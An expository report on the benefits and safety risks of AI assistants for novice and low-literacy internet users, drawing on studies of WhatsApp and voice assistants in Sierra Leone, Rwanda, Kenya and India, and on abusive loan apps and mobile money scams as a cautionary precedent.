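# Safety risks of AI assistants for first-time and low-literacy internet users

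## Who novice users are and how AI assistants reach them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks in conversation, by text or voice. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Assistants now reach people who are new to the internet or have difficulty reading, often through WhatsApp or an ordinary phone call. Some researchers and funders want to offer assistants to these people immediately, because they often have no other source of advice. Others want protections in place before millions of people depend on the assistants.

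*First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (C R, Voora et al., 2025) describes a small trial in which a 35-year-old security guard on a university campus in South India used an experimental assistant. He told it that he came from the village of Ponnala and wanted to open a stationery shop, and asked which government schemes were open to him. The assistant listed schemes, with the conditions and application steps for each. A correct list could save him a trip to a cybercafé, where people in his position often pay for help with forms that are nominally free. But the list would have sounded just as helpful if it had included a scheme that his state does not run.

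### Literacy, experience and language

A novice user is someone who is new to the internet or does not read well enough to use text-based services easily. Researchers who design technology for poor communities use a broader, related term, "emergent users", which C R and colleagues define as people with limited literacy, digital familiarity or language support. These three difficulties have different causes.

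Low literacy keeps people from reading a menu or typing a question. People who read well but have little experience online may still not know that the top search result can be an advertisement, or that a real bank never asks for a PIN. Even an experienced, highly educated Hausa speaker can get poor answers in Hausa because developers had little Hausa text to train the model on.

People can read well and still have little experience of the web. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who had a WhatsApp assistant for schoolwork. The teachers read as part of their job, and in a survey of one group, 95% named English as a main language at home and 91% used WhatsApp daily, but only 3% searched the web daily for help with teaching. They are not novice users, but they have used the internet largely for messaging.

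In the campus trial, by contrast, the 15 participants faced all three difficulties at once. They were low-paid cleaners, guards and attendants. Three had no formal schooling, and most of the others had stopped at or before Class 10. They tried both the experimental assistant and myScheme, a government app that provides the same information through a form. The app is available only in English and Hindi, and 12 of the 15 spoke Telugu. The form asked whether they held "below poverty line" status and whether they worked in the organised or unorganised sector, and only two people completed it without help. Those who gave up may have had trouble with the reading, the language or the drop-down menus, and the trial was too small to separate these causes. The participants preferred the assistant, but the researchers who ran the comparison had also built it.

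Difficulties with reading, digital skills and language need different remedies. CGAP's *Beyond the Chat* describes how Digital Green, a non-profit, adapted its farming assistant Farmer.Chat for rural women. Voice notes and photographs reduced the need to read but did not teach digital skills, so Digital Green also introduces the assistant to farmers in groups, such as women's self-help groups. To address language difficulties, it collects voice samples and local farming terms in Kikuyu, Bhojpuri, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. A remedy for one difficulty can also worsen another. Switching from text to voice helps people who cannot read, but it adds speech recognition, which tends to work worst in the languages with the least recorded speech.

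### How many people are coming online, and how many use assistants

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, or 76% of the world's population, up from 6.1 billion in 2025. About 2 billion remain offline. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, where only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind.

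The GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade body, counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device, and finds 4.8 billion of them. About 160 million people joined this group in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. Part of the gap between 4.8 and 6.3 billion is presumably people who go online through a shared or borrowed phone, although the two bodies also use different methods and dates. People share access to assistants too. In Sierra Leone, 40% of the surveyed teachers had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot, so a single account can have several users, some of them less experienced than its owner.

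Most people who are offline live within mobile coverage, and the GSMA puts their number at 3.1 billion. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92% of the population, but 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women don't use mobile internet, compared with 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The largest barrier is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-capable phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Prices have risen since, because AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. Many people may therefore first talk to an AI assistant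 on a basic phone or on someone else's.

Use of AI is growing from a lower base. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the previous period. By the same estimates, the share was 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones, a gap that had widened by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, nonetheless generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that one in five small firms it surveyed across six developing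 economies uses an AI chatbot.

None of these figures measures use by novices. The people included in the 15.4% average could be mostly students and office workers in cities, and shares of web traffic don't identify the users.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) provides the closest look at what people in such countries ask. It draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal matters, as opposed to paid work or coursework, account for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Health accounts for 10.1% of conversations in India and 17.3% in Brazil. Translation between Urdu and English is the largest topic in Pakistan, and ways to earn money online rank among the top five topics in both India and Pakistan. One Nigerian user asked ChatGPT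 what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped responding.

People also disclosed more over time. The share of conversations in which users expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The software that classified the conversations overcounts such disclosures (human readers agreed with only 35% of the ones it flagged), so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

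Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited all these participants through Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work, and describe them as digitally literate and largely proficient in English. The data do not include people who encounter AI mainly through WhatsApp. The study is good evidence that users in these countries ask AI assistants about health and money, but weak evidence of how a first-time user would phrase such questions. The researchers did not test whether the answers were right.

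### The channels

General assistants reach new users most directly inside messaging apps. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has built its Meta AI assistant into the app, so WhatsApp users don't have to find a website or install anything else. Some phone companies sell data plans that cover only social media and messaging, or include a basic version of WhatsApp for free. Customers on these plans may be able to ask an assistant questions at no extra cost but have to pay to open a web page to check the answers.

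Phone companies have also given away subscriptions. In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an assistant that searches the web. Its rival Jio followed in October with 18 months of Google's paid Gemini plan, at first for customers aged 18 to 25 with unlimited 5G. These offers make strong general models available to many people, but using them requires a fairly good phone and network. The ITU estimates that 5G reaches 4% of the population in low-income countries.

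Charities and governments more often run restricted assistants, which cover one subject and draw on material that their operators have vetted. Users reach the Sierra Leone assistant as a WhatsApp contact. A program forwards each message to an OpenAI model with standing instructions to stick to education, use short and simple language, and assume a classroom with few resources. Farmer.Chat draws on advice videos and checked data about planting, irrigation and pests. CGAP reports that it had 125,000 users and 1.5 million messages by February 2025. That is about 12 messages per user, which is hardly enough to learn where the tool fails. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts its reach at 460,000 farmers. In Kenya, Digital Green arranged with the mobile operator Safaricom for farmers to use Farmer.Chat without data charges. Those farmers sent nearly 1.2 times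 as many messages as users without the subsidy, though the subsidy was not randomly assigned.

People with basic phones need other routes. Text messages and USSD, the short-code menus used to check airtime, work without an internet connection but require some reading. Interactive voice response (IVR) requires none, because callers listen to recorded audio and press keys to choose what they hear, but it can offer only what someone has recorded. With a language model, callers can ask their own questions aloud. In southeast India, the start-up Farm Vaidya runs voice agents that talk with Telugu-speaking farmers over their mobile phones. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research institutes, has published lessons from the project. The World Bank recommends offering advice by voice call on basic phones to people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone.

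### How a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

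Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to text that people wrote. Further training favours answers that human raters or automatic graders score well. The training formula has no term for truth. The model can still answer accurately because true statements are often common and consistent in the training text, and because graders reward them.

Suppose a farmer asks how much of a deworming drug to give a goat. Many documents in the model's training data give doses in millilitres per kilogram, so the model gets the form of the answer right. But the dose itself may have appeared only a few times, or for sheep, or for another strength of the drug. Some number still gets the highest probability, and the answer reads as smoothly as a correct one would. Developers train models to admit ignorance, with partial success. The newest models make fewer such errors than older ones, but low-cost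 public services do not always use them. The Sierra Leone assistant used GPT-3.5 Turbo during the study and moved to GPT-4o mini afterwards.

Many restricted assistants add retrieval, in which the program searches a fixed set of documents and gives the model the best passages along with the question. The assistant in the campus trial did this with the government's scheme data. Retrieval helps when the documents are accurate and the search finds the right one. Voice assistants must also convert speech to text and back. If the software transcribes the name of a crop incorrectly, the farmer gets a correct answer about the wrong crop. An answer can also be correct for somewhere other than where the user lives. The World Bank describes a medical system used in Nigeria that was trained on data from rich countries and called for more lab tests than made sense locally.

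An experienced user who doubts an answer can check it by opening a few web pages. Björkegren and colleagues show why this is harder in some African countries. In a 2022 survey of internet users in five African countries, 76% used social networks daily, but only 29% used web search daily. When the researchers ran the Sierra Leone teachers' questions through Google, loading one result took about 2,500 kilobytes on average, roughly three thousand times as much data as the assistant's reply, which took less than one kilobyte. Only 2.2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean websites.

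Novice users face further obstacles to checking an assistant's answers. A spoken answer leaves no text to reread or compare, and a link doesn't help someone who cannot read the page. C R and colleagues cite earlier research in which emergent users often stopped at the first satisfactory result. Neighbours and relatives can help with familiar matters. A vet or farm adviser would be a better check, but people often set up these assistants because such experts are scarce.

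### Mobile money and digital credit

Many people in Africa and South Asia had a financial account on their phone before they had the internet. Mobile money is an account with a phone company that lets the holder store and send money from any phone. Safaricom launched the best-known service, M-Pesa, in Kenya in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the account. To pay someone, the customer uses a menu to enter the recipient's phone number, an amount and a PIN. The recipient can then withdraw the money as cash from another agent. The transfer takes seconds and is hard to reverse, so a fraudster needs only to learn the PIN or persuade the customer to send money.

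Digital credit builds on these accounts. It is a small, short-term loan that software approves automatically and pays out by phone. The lender computes a score from records such as airtime purchases and past transfers, and a borrower with no bank account or payslip can have the money within minutes. Kenya's M-Shwari, which Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched in 2012, charged a flat fee of 7.5% for 30 days, or about 91% a year before compounding (7.5 × 365 ÷ 30). Lending apps offer the same kind of loan on a smartphone, often in exchange for access to the borrower's contacts and messages. A novice user may now ask an assistant whether to accept such an offer.

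### Four ways it can go wrong

An assistant may give novice users worse answers than it gives others because of their language, spelling or way of describing a problem. Overreliance means following an assistant's advice when it is wrong, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning, whereas persuasion offers evidence and argument. Criminals can use the models behind these assistants to write convincing messages or hold whole conversations in the victim's language, which makes scams cheaper to run.

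## The case for giving novice users assistants now

Supporters of early access know that assistants make mistakes, but they think those mistakes do less harm than leaving people without an assistant.

Vota (2025), co-founder of the development-technology site ICTworks, writes in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that he expects withholding generative AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) will soon be "as morally indefensible as denying any other life-saving intervention". The World Health Organization estimates that the world is short of 2.8 million physicians, and Vota sees no realistic plan to train them. Many patients therefore face a choice between "AI-assisted care and no care at all". HIFA's *Dr Bot*, a forum post about the book of that name, quotes a similar complaint that people compare AI with the very best doctors, when for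 most of the world the right comparison "is with getting no medical attention at all".

Information alone could help some patients. According to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative publishes opportunity analysis on direct-to-consumer health chatbots*, people often miss out on care because they don't know when to seek it. A WhatsApp assistant that tells a father which fevers can wait until morning would help with this, if its advice is correct. Assistants also answer when clinics and offices are closed, and they let people ask about things they would hide from a nurse or a neighbour, such as HIV testing and reproductive health (Stanford, 2025).

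Supporters conclude that making novice users wait for assistants also harms people. This harm is harder to see than the harm from bad advice, because nobody keeps a record of people who would have gone to a clinic if someone had advised it.

Vota's medical evidence is weaker than his moral argument. He cites a Microsoft system that was four times as accurate as physicians at diagnosis, and a meta-analysis that found no significant difference overall between AI models and physicians. Those results don't show what happens when someone with little schooling describes a child's illness in a voice note and acts on the reply alone. Vota wants AI to support health workers, who would still talk to patients and weigh decisions with them. In a comment below the article, Chris Zielinski asks how much staff time the AI saves if a trained person must be present whenever it is in use. Keeping the health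 worker makes the assistant safer, but it would then reach far fewer people, which weakens the case for offering it.

### How often is there no one to ask?

Farmers in many countries are supposed to get advice from extension agents, who visit villages to teach better methods. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe et al., 2024) reports that Kenya has one agent for every 1,000 to 5,000 farmers, while the recommended ratio is one to 400. In a phone survey of 450 Kenyan users of the Farmer.Chat assistant, 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative to it (60 Decibels, *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study*, 2025).

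The same farmers had other sources of advice, though. When interviewers asked which sources of farming information they trusted, 45% named friends, family or community members, 43% social media, 33% extension workers and 25% agricultural dealers. One man said he checked the app's recommendations with his agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies and animal medicines, before applying them.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a share p of an assistant's answers is right, that the user acts on all of them, that a right answer gains the user b and that a wrong one costs h. Compared with no advice, the assistant helps on average if

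p × b > (1 − p) × h

An assistant that gets 90% of answers right is better than no assistant as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than nine times the benefit of a right one. Many questions about planting dates would meet this condition, but some about drug doses would not. If the user would otherwise have asked a person, the assistant's advantage is (p − q) × (b + h), where p and q are the shares of questions that the assistant and the person answer correctly, b is the benefit of a right answer, and h is the harm from a wrong one. The advantage is negative whenever the person is more reliable, so an assistant that is much better than nothing can still do harm by replacing a good vet.

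Staff shortages can also make advice less useful, as when an assistant correctly tells someone to go to a clinic that has no nurse. RP Research Digest's *What does AI progress mean for health systems* warns that easier access to information and diagnosis may increase demand for care faster than countries can expand supply.

### GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered recipients in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-based assistant on WhatsApp alongside one-time transfers of about $1,000. These recipients are closer to novice users than most groups studied in this field. GiveDirectly let them ask the assistant about anything because it believes poor people know best what they need, which is also why it gives them cash. Most recipients already used WhatsApp, so they were not all new to the internet, and GiveDirectly has not reported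 how well they read.

GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports 21,169 interactions, including voice notes, photos and taps on menu buttons, from 832 recipients between November 2025 and April 2026. That is about 25 per person. Take-up is unclear because GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility* gives 832 as the number of people offered access.

The charity expected questions about spending plans, business ideas and its own programme. People asked those, but quickly moved on to other subjects. One wrote, "Why does my child cough at night?" Another reported conflicts with a spouse, and a third asked how to buy livestock without being cheated by traders. Use peaked in the late morning, in mid-afternoon and around nine in the evening. A focus group participant's remark, "The robots work at night," became the title of the charity's account.

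Privacy also mattered to users. GiveDirectly explains that people in close-knit villages hesitate to share information that could expose them to scams, pressure or criticism. Many confided in the assistant because it was not a person, but staff could read their messages. The charity told recipients this when they enrolled, and it removes identifying details before analysing the data. It also monitors conversations for signs of danger and can phone the person concerned, so messages cannot be anonymous at that stage.

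The assistant had some restrictions, despite being labelled unrestricted. It is instructed to respond to questions on dangerous topics only by telling the user to contact GiveDirectly's call centre. Messages about self-harm, abuse or other safety matters also trigger an alert to the call-centre team. Staff tested it on difficult cases before the launch. Recipients could ignore the assistant without affecting their payments.

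These are sensible precautions for 832 people. Neither of the charity's two accounts includes the number of messages that triggered the precautions, or the number that should have but did not. The accounts also don't specify whether a coughing child counts as a dangerous topic, or whether anyone answers the call centre's phone at night. Both points matter because part of the case for the assistant is that it helps parents who have nobody to ask at night.

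GiveDirectly acknowledges that the tool's Kinyarwanda was inconsistent and its voice features were slow and unreliable, although many people who read little use such tools mainly through voice notes. The model also had much better information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages, so its answers about local markets and services were less useful the further people lived from the city. All three faults most affect the weakest readers in the most remote places. Someone who reads well and speaks English could avoid the language and voice problems.

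The charity's blog also describes Latifah, a farmer whose weekly profit rose from $5 to $30. She had invested $300 in her farm and bought a smartphone, which she used to look up prices and send pictures to customers. It is impossible to tell from one story how much of the increase, if any, came from the assistant rather than the cash.

GiveDirectly is comparing different standing instructions for the assistant, and will then compare recipients who get cash alone with those who get cash and the assistant. It will not expand the programme unless economic outcomes improve meaningfully, and writes that "People like it" is not enough. Few providers publicly commit to such a condition. However, GiveDirectly names no level of harm that would make it stop.

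### An assistant compared with web search

The Sierra Leone study of 469 teachers offers a more careful comparison, between an assistant and web search. Over 17 months the teachers sent 40,350 messages to their WhatsApp assistant, and 69% of conversations asked for facts or explanations of concepts, which a search engine could in principle have supplied. The median teacher was active only about one day a month and sent three messages. The share active in a given month fell from 70% at the start to about 25% by the seventeenth month. Even so, Björkegren and colleagues found that more of the surveyed teachers used the assistant each month than used web search for teaching.

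Cost explains part of the appeal of assistants. The researchers priced a web page by the mobile data needed to load it, and an AI answer by its data plus the computing that produced it. Loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41, while a thousand AI answers cost $30.70 in early 2022 and $0.30 in 2024. The operator pays for the computing, so a teacher using an assistant pays only for the data. A thousand answers contain less than a megabyte of text, which costs the teacher under a tenth of a cent, compared with the full $2.41 for a thousand web pages.

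To compare quality, the researchers drew 100 of the teachers' questions and recruited 25 teachers from around the world to judge the replies. Each judge saw ten questions, each paired with either the assistant's answer or the text of one of Google's top five results. The judges did not know which source a reply came from. On five-point scales, they rated the assistant's answers higher than the web results by 1.23 points for relevance and 1.12 for helpfulness. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the assistant's answers and 31% of the web results.

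The test was somewhat unfair to web search, because people who search usually look at several results, and for 74% of the questions at least one of the top five contained most of the ideas in the assistant's answer. But reading several pages on a small screen is slow and expensive, so the gap the teachers faced in practice may have been as large as the one the judges reported. Judges from other countries may also have missed mistakes about Sierra Leone. The researchers confirmed at least three false answers among the 100, including a claim that English has no two-letter words, but the newer model the assistant now uses got all three questions right.

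The access argument holds up well for teachers. An error rate of about one in ten is tolerable when a wrong answer does little harm and the reader is likely to notice it. Björkegren and colleagues are cautious about applying the result to other people. The teachers used English, in which models perform best, were skilled at judging whether an answer was true, and had received one to several hours of training. Still, some teachers in the early pilots struggled to phrase questions that the assistant could use. Teachers with a bachelor's degree used it 130% more than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people with less education may need a more refined design. They did not measure whether lessons improved or pupils learned more.

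### A million downloads of FarmerChat

Digital Green's farming assistant Farmer.Chat (now usually written FarmerChat) has gone furthest in putting the access view into practice. In 2024, Singh and colleagues counted 15,000 users in four countries. Cserep (2026) reports in *AI for agriculture* that by March 2026 people had downloaded the app more than a million times and sent it over 10 million questions in more than 15 languages and dialects. About 70% of active monthly users say they apply its advice.

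Digital Green designed the app for people with low literacy, but the Kenyan survey suggests it mostly reaches others. Of the 450 users, 51% had a university, polytechnic or higher education, and only 1% had no schooling. Four in five named text search among the most useful features, while 19% named voice. 60 Decibels concludes the app is "not reaching the lowest-literacy farmers".

The survey's most useful part tested whether farmers who said they had applied the app's advice had followed it. Interviewers knew each farmer's last three questions to the app, but not its answers. They asked what the farmer had done as a result, and analysts later compared those accounts with the app's recommendations. Two thirds of the farmers said they had acted on the app's response. Among those whose actions the analysts could compare, 39% had followed the recommendation completely, 41% partly and 20% not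 at all. One farmer reported buying pesticide after the app recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies.

Only about a quarter of all the farmers surveyed described doing just what the app had advised. Some of the others may have sensibly adapted the advice to what they could afford. Others may have misunderstood it, since 36% did not find all the information easy to understand, most often because the language was too difficult. The survey cannot separate these groups, and it did not check whether the recommendations were correct. It is therefore hard to know how much the app contributed to the "much better" season that 78% of farmers credited to it. There was no comparison group, and farmers who never opened the app would also have been pleased with a season of good rain.

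A larger project found the same pattern. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farming assistants, including FarmerChat, in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a survey of more than 800 farmers, satisfaction was well above the usual level for digital farm services, and women were more satisfied than men. But a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to have trouble. Among farmers who had not applied the advice, half gave a lack of money or supplies as the reason. The sample was also better educated than smallholders generally.

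Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) are observing how farmers use FarmerChat in the field. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports their early observations that voice is particularly important for less educated farmers and that women benefit when their peers help introduce them to the app. People new to smartphones may need help before they can use the app alone. IFPRI has not yet published the full results.

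### What the trials can settle

Two large randomised trials will test whether FarmerChat makes farmers better off. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes the Kenyan trial, which divides 600 villages in Nakuru County into four equal groups. Farmers in one group get help installing the app, another group watches a short video about a local farmer, a third gets both, and the fourth gets neither. The researchers plan to survey 3,000 farmers about their knowledge, farming methods, decisions, harvests and income. The trial runs until March 2027.

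*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) describes a trial covering 317 kebeles (the country's smallest administrative units) and about 2,600 farming households in the Oromia region. In one group of kebeles, extension agents learn to use the FarmerChat app. In a second group, they also introduce it to farmers. A third group gets neither the training nor the introduction. This design can show whether training the agents is enough, which would suit farmers who cannot use the app themselves. The trial runs until January 2028.

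Neither trial has reported results. Other studies are at an earlier stage. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, for example, describes a Kenyan pilot that runs until January 2027, with the full trial to follow. One completed trial of a similar assistant for Kenyan entrepreneurs found mixed effects on their businesses.

Even good results will leave some effects undetected. The Ethiopian researchers calculate that they have an 80% chance of detecting a 21% rise in farm revenue. A 10% rise would be valuable to a poor household, but the trial could easily miss it. Averages can also hide losses. Digital credit, for example, may help most borrowers and ruin a few.

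Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose an assistant's advice seriously injured one user in every thousand. Even if staff recognised every injury, a pilot with 832 people would have about a 43% chance of finding none (0.999⁸³²). Among a million users, the same rate would mean a thousand injuries. A pilot that finds no serious injuries is therefore weak evidence that a national service would be safe.

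Supporters of early access have a good argument against requiring proof of benefit first. Trials take years and models change within months, so the proof would always be about an older product, and people would go without an assistant in the meantime. By the time the Ethiopian trial has results, for example, its users may no longer have the version of FarmerChat it tested. But the same argument weakens the supporters' own evidence, because every update can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. Rapid change is therefore a better reason to measure continuously than to skip measurement.

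### What divides the two views

Both sides want novice users to have safe assistants. Vota calls for regulators to fast-track health tools that have proved effective in similar settings, and to check that they suit the local culture. GiveDirectly built its guardrails before launch. People who want protection first do not propose to keep farmers and patients offline permanently.

The two sides disagree about the order of the steps. Supporters of early access think providers should start with reasonable precautions, watch what happens and correct mistakes, because real use reveals problems that no laboratory test would find. Their opponents think checks, limits and a way to get redress should exist before a service has millions of users, because by then its mistakes have already harmed many people.

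If users would normally have no other advice, anyone who wants to delay an assistant should have to show that it does more harm than its absence. If users already have other advice, or cannot recognise a bad answer, the provider should have to show that its product is safe for them. Supporters of access also differ on how much proof is needed before expanding. GiveDirectly requires itself to prove benefit first, while FarmerChat passed a million downloads before its trials had finished. On the Effective Altruism Forum, GiveDirectly asked readers how good an assistant's command of a language must be before anyone deploys it at scale, but did not suggest a figure.

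## The case for protection before scale: lending apps and mobile money fraud

People who want protection before scale rely heavily on what happened when borrowing and payments moved to the phone. By 2019, seven years after digital credit began in Kenya, it had spread around the world and lenders had paid out billions of dollars, according to *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit. The organisation warns that the most vulnerable people are more susceptible to fraud and exploitation when they enter formal finance through a digital loan.

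Among mobile money users in Uganda, borrowing is more common than basic financial knowledge. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 1,001 people who used mobile money or similar services. Of these, 57% had taken a mobile loan, up from 28% in a 2021 survey, but only 35% could answer three of four basic questions about interest, inflation, arithmetic and risk. Fewer than half of the borrowers mentioned that a default could affect their future credit. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* reports that credit bureaus in Kenya had negative records on 3.2 million people by 2020, and that most of the defaults involved mobile loans.

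The researchers also argue that few victims complained, so the harm went unnoticed and regulators acted only after the services had millions of customers. The three most popular loan products in Kenya in 2020 all worked through M-Pesa, so customers could borrow from a familiar phone menu. AI assistants are now spreading in a similar way, through apps such as WhatsApp that people already use. But the researchers were writing about loans and transfers, and whether their argument also applies to assistants depends on how the harm came about.

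### How abusive lending apps worked

For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 people in India who had used instant loan apps. They were city residents on low or middle incomes, including tailors, carpenters and taxi drivers, and all had lost income during the pandemic. Some asked relatives or friends to download the apps and fill in the applications for them, so the group probably included a few novice users.

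The apps attracted them with speed. Banks required certificates, guarantors and home visits, which were especially hard for people with little education. An app asked for a name, an address, a selfie and identity numbers, and one woman had the money within five minutes.

The cost was harder to see. Many apps deducted fees of 20% to 25% from the loan before paying it out, and charged interest as well. Someone who borrowed 2,000 rupees (about $27) might receive 1,500 and still owe 2,000. Before interest, that is a 33% charge on the money received, or about 406% a year on a 30-day loan before compounding, compared with 91% for M-Shwari by the same method.

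The apps also asked for access to contacts, photos, location and messages. Borrowers often agreed without reading the terms, or saw the request as a fair test of their honesty. One compared it with pawning gold and said that "digitally we have to pledge all our information". Repaying a small loan unlocked a bigger one. One man ended up with loans from four apps. He had borrowed from one to repay a friend who had helped him repay another.

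When a borrower paid late, some lenders called and texted repeatedly, then searched the borrower's contact list for people they believed, sometimes wrongly, to be close to the borrower. They sent these people accusations about the borrower on WhatsApp. One man told the interviewers that a lender had sent his photo and details to friends and family. He lost friends and his job, and attempted suicide. Some of these debts were as small as 2,000 rupees. Messaging everyone a borrower knows costs almost nothing, while a debt that small would hardly justify the expense of sending a collector to the borrower's home.

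### Cases from India, Kenya and Nigeria

At least 60 Indians killed themselves after abuse and threats from loan apps, according to BBC News' *Inside the deadly instant loan app scam that blackmails with nudes* (2023). A cybersecurity expert quoted in Newslaundry's *The death trap that's India's illegal loan apps* (2022) counted at least 64 such deaths in one year. Neither figure is official. Some collectors edited borrowers' photos and posted them on adult websites, according to Newslaundry's *Fraud, intimidation, suicide* (2023). One of the victims in the BBC's report was a Mumbai property lawyer, so education alone did not protect people.

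Illegal lending apps were easy to find. A working group of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, searched 81 app stores in January and February 2021 using words such as "instant loan". It found more than 1,100 lending apps, and over 600 of them were illegal, The Hindu reported.

*Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) found that debt collectors had harassed 33% of people who used mobile loans, overdrafts, credit cards or instalment plans in the previous 12 months. This figure covers ordinary lenders as well as abusive apps. Most of the harassment came by call or text, and women reported more public shaming and physical intimidation than men. *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (2024) cites a smaller Kenyan study in which 20 participants described apps that called the contacts of people who had never applied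 for a loan.

The best evidence for Nigeria comes from the apps' code. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 435 Android loan apps from five countries. An Android app must declare which data it may ask to read, and the researchers compared these declarations with each country's rules. Of 191 apps that Nigeria's regulator had approved, 92 asked for data that Nigerian rules forbid lenders to collect, such as contacts, call logs and photos. The equivalent figure for Kenya was 13 of 33 approved apps.

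A declaration shows only that an app could take the data, so the researchers ran the riskiest apps on a cheap phone and recorded what they sent. Thirty-seven transmitted sensitive data as soon as they had permission, before the user had registered, so even someone who decided against a loan could have their contact list taken. Akanji and colleagues reproduce a message that a lender sent to a late payer's contacts, saying "he is a criminal and he is declared wanted". After the researchers shared their results, Google removed 93 of the apps from its store.

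### Common mobile money scams

A lending app keeps its hold on a customer for weeks, whereas a mobile money scam can be over in minutes. In one common version, a caller claims to work for the phone company, says there is a problem with the account, and asks for the PIN. This works because real companies do call their customers. About 40% of Kenyans in the 2025 survey had recognised a scam because the call came from an ordinary number.

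The "mistaken" transfer is the most common trick in Kenya and Uganda. The victim gets a text that looks like a payment notice, then a call from someone who says they sent the money by accident and wants it back. No money has arrived, so a victim who "returns" it is sending their own. The story is believable because real mistakes of this kind are common. In Kenya, 80% of people who use payment services have sent money to the wrong number.

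Other messages promise a prize or a loan but ask for a payment or account details first. For *Easy Come, Easy Go*, Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut (2025) collected 89 examples from 73 Kenyans. Of these, 32 imitated M-Pesa, 19 announced winnings and 13 offered loans. A few pretended to come from a child at boarding school who needed 1,950 shillings for a calculator and clipboard before the next day's exam.

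Most of these 73 people were young and well educated. To protect themselves, they compared the sender's number with M-Pesa's official one or checked whether their account balance had changed. Both checks involve reading short texts closely. A person who reads with difficulty may have to ask someone nearby for help, but callers often press for a quick decision.

Mobile money agents can also cheat customers. In Uganda, 8% of people said an agent had charged them an extra fee in their latest transaction, while almost nobody in Kenya did. Researchers who posed as customers in Uganda found that agents displayed a price list on 58% of visits but stated the fee aloud on only 4%, so a customer who cannot read the list has little chance of noticing an overcharge.

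### How many people lose money

In the 2025 surveys, 70% of Kenyans reported a fraud attempt in the previous 12 months and 14% had lost money. The figures were 61% and 9% in Uganda (Blackmon and colleagues), and 86% and 6% in Tanzania (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Tanzania 2025*, 2025). *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey* (Blackmon, Mazer and Warren, 2021) found that 56% of respondents had received a scam call or text between January and October 2020. That earlier survey was done by phone and covered a different period, so the 56% and 70% figures for Kenya do not show a trend.

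Other surveys find lower rates. In a World Bank study covered by Mwakilishi's *Kenya’s Mobile Money Boom Faces Threat from Sophisticated Scams* (2025), nearly half of Kenyan mobile users reported a scam attempt within a year. In Nigeria, the share was 23% in a 2024 survey cited by Visa. CGAP's *Findex 2025 why financial inclusion needs to be more responsible* reports that nearly 30% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were exposed to scams, but only 2% of mobile phone owners there lost money to one in the past year.

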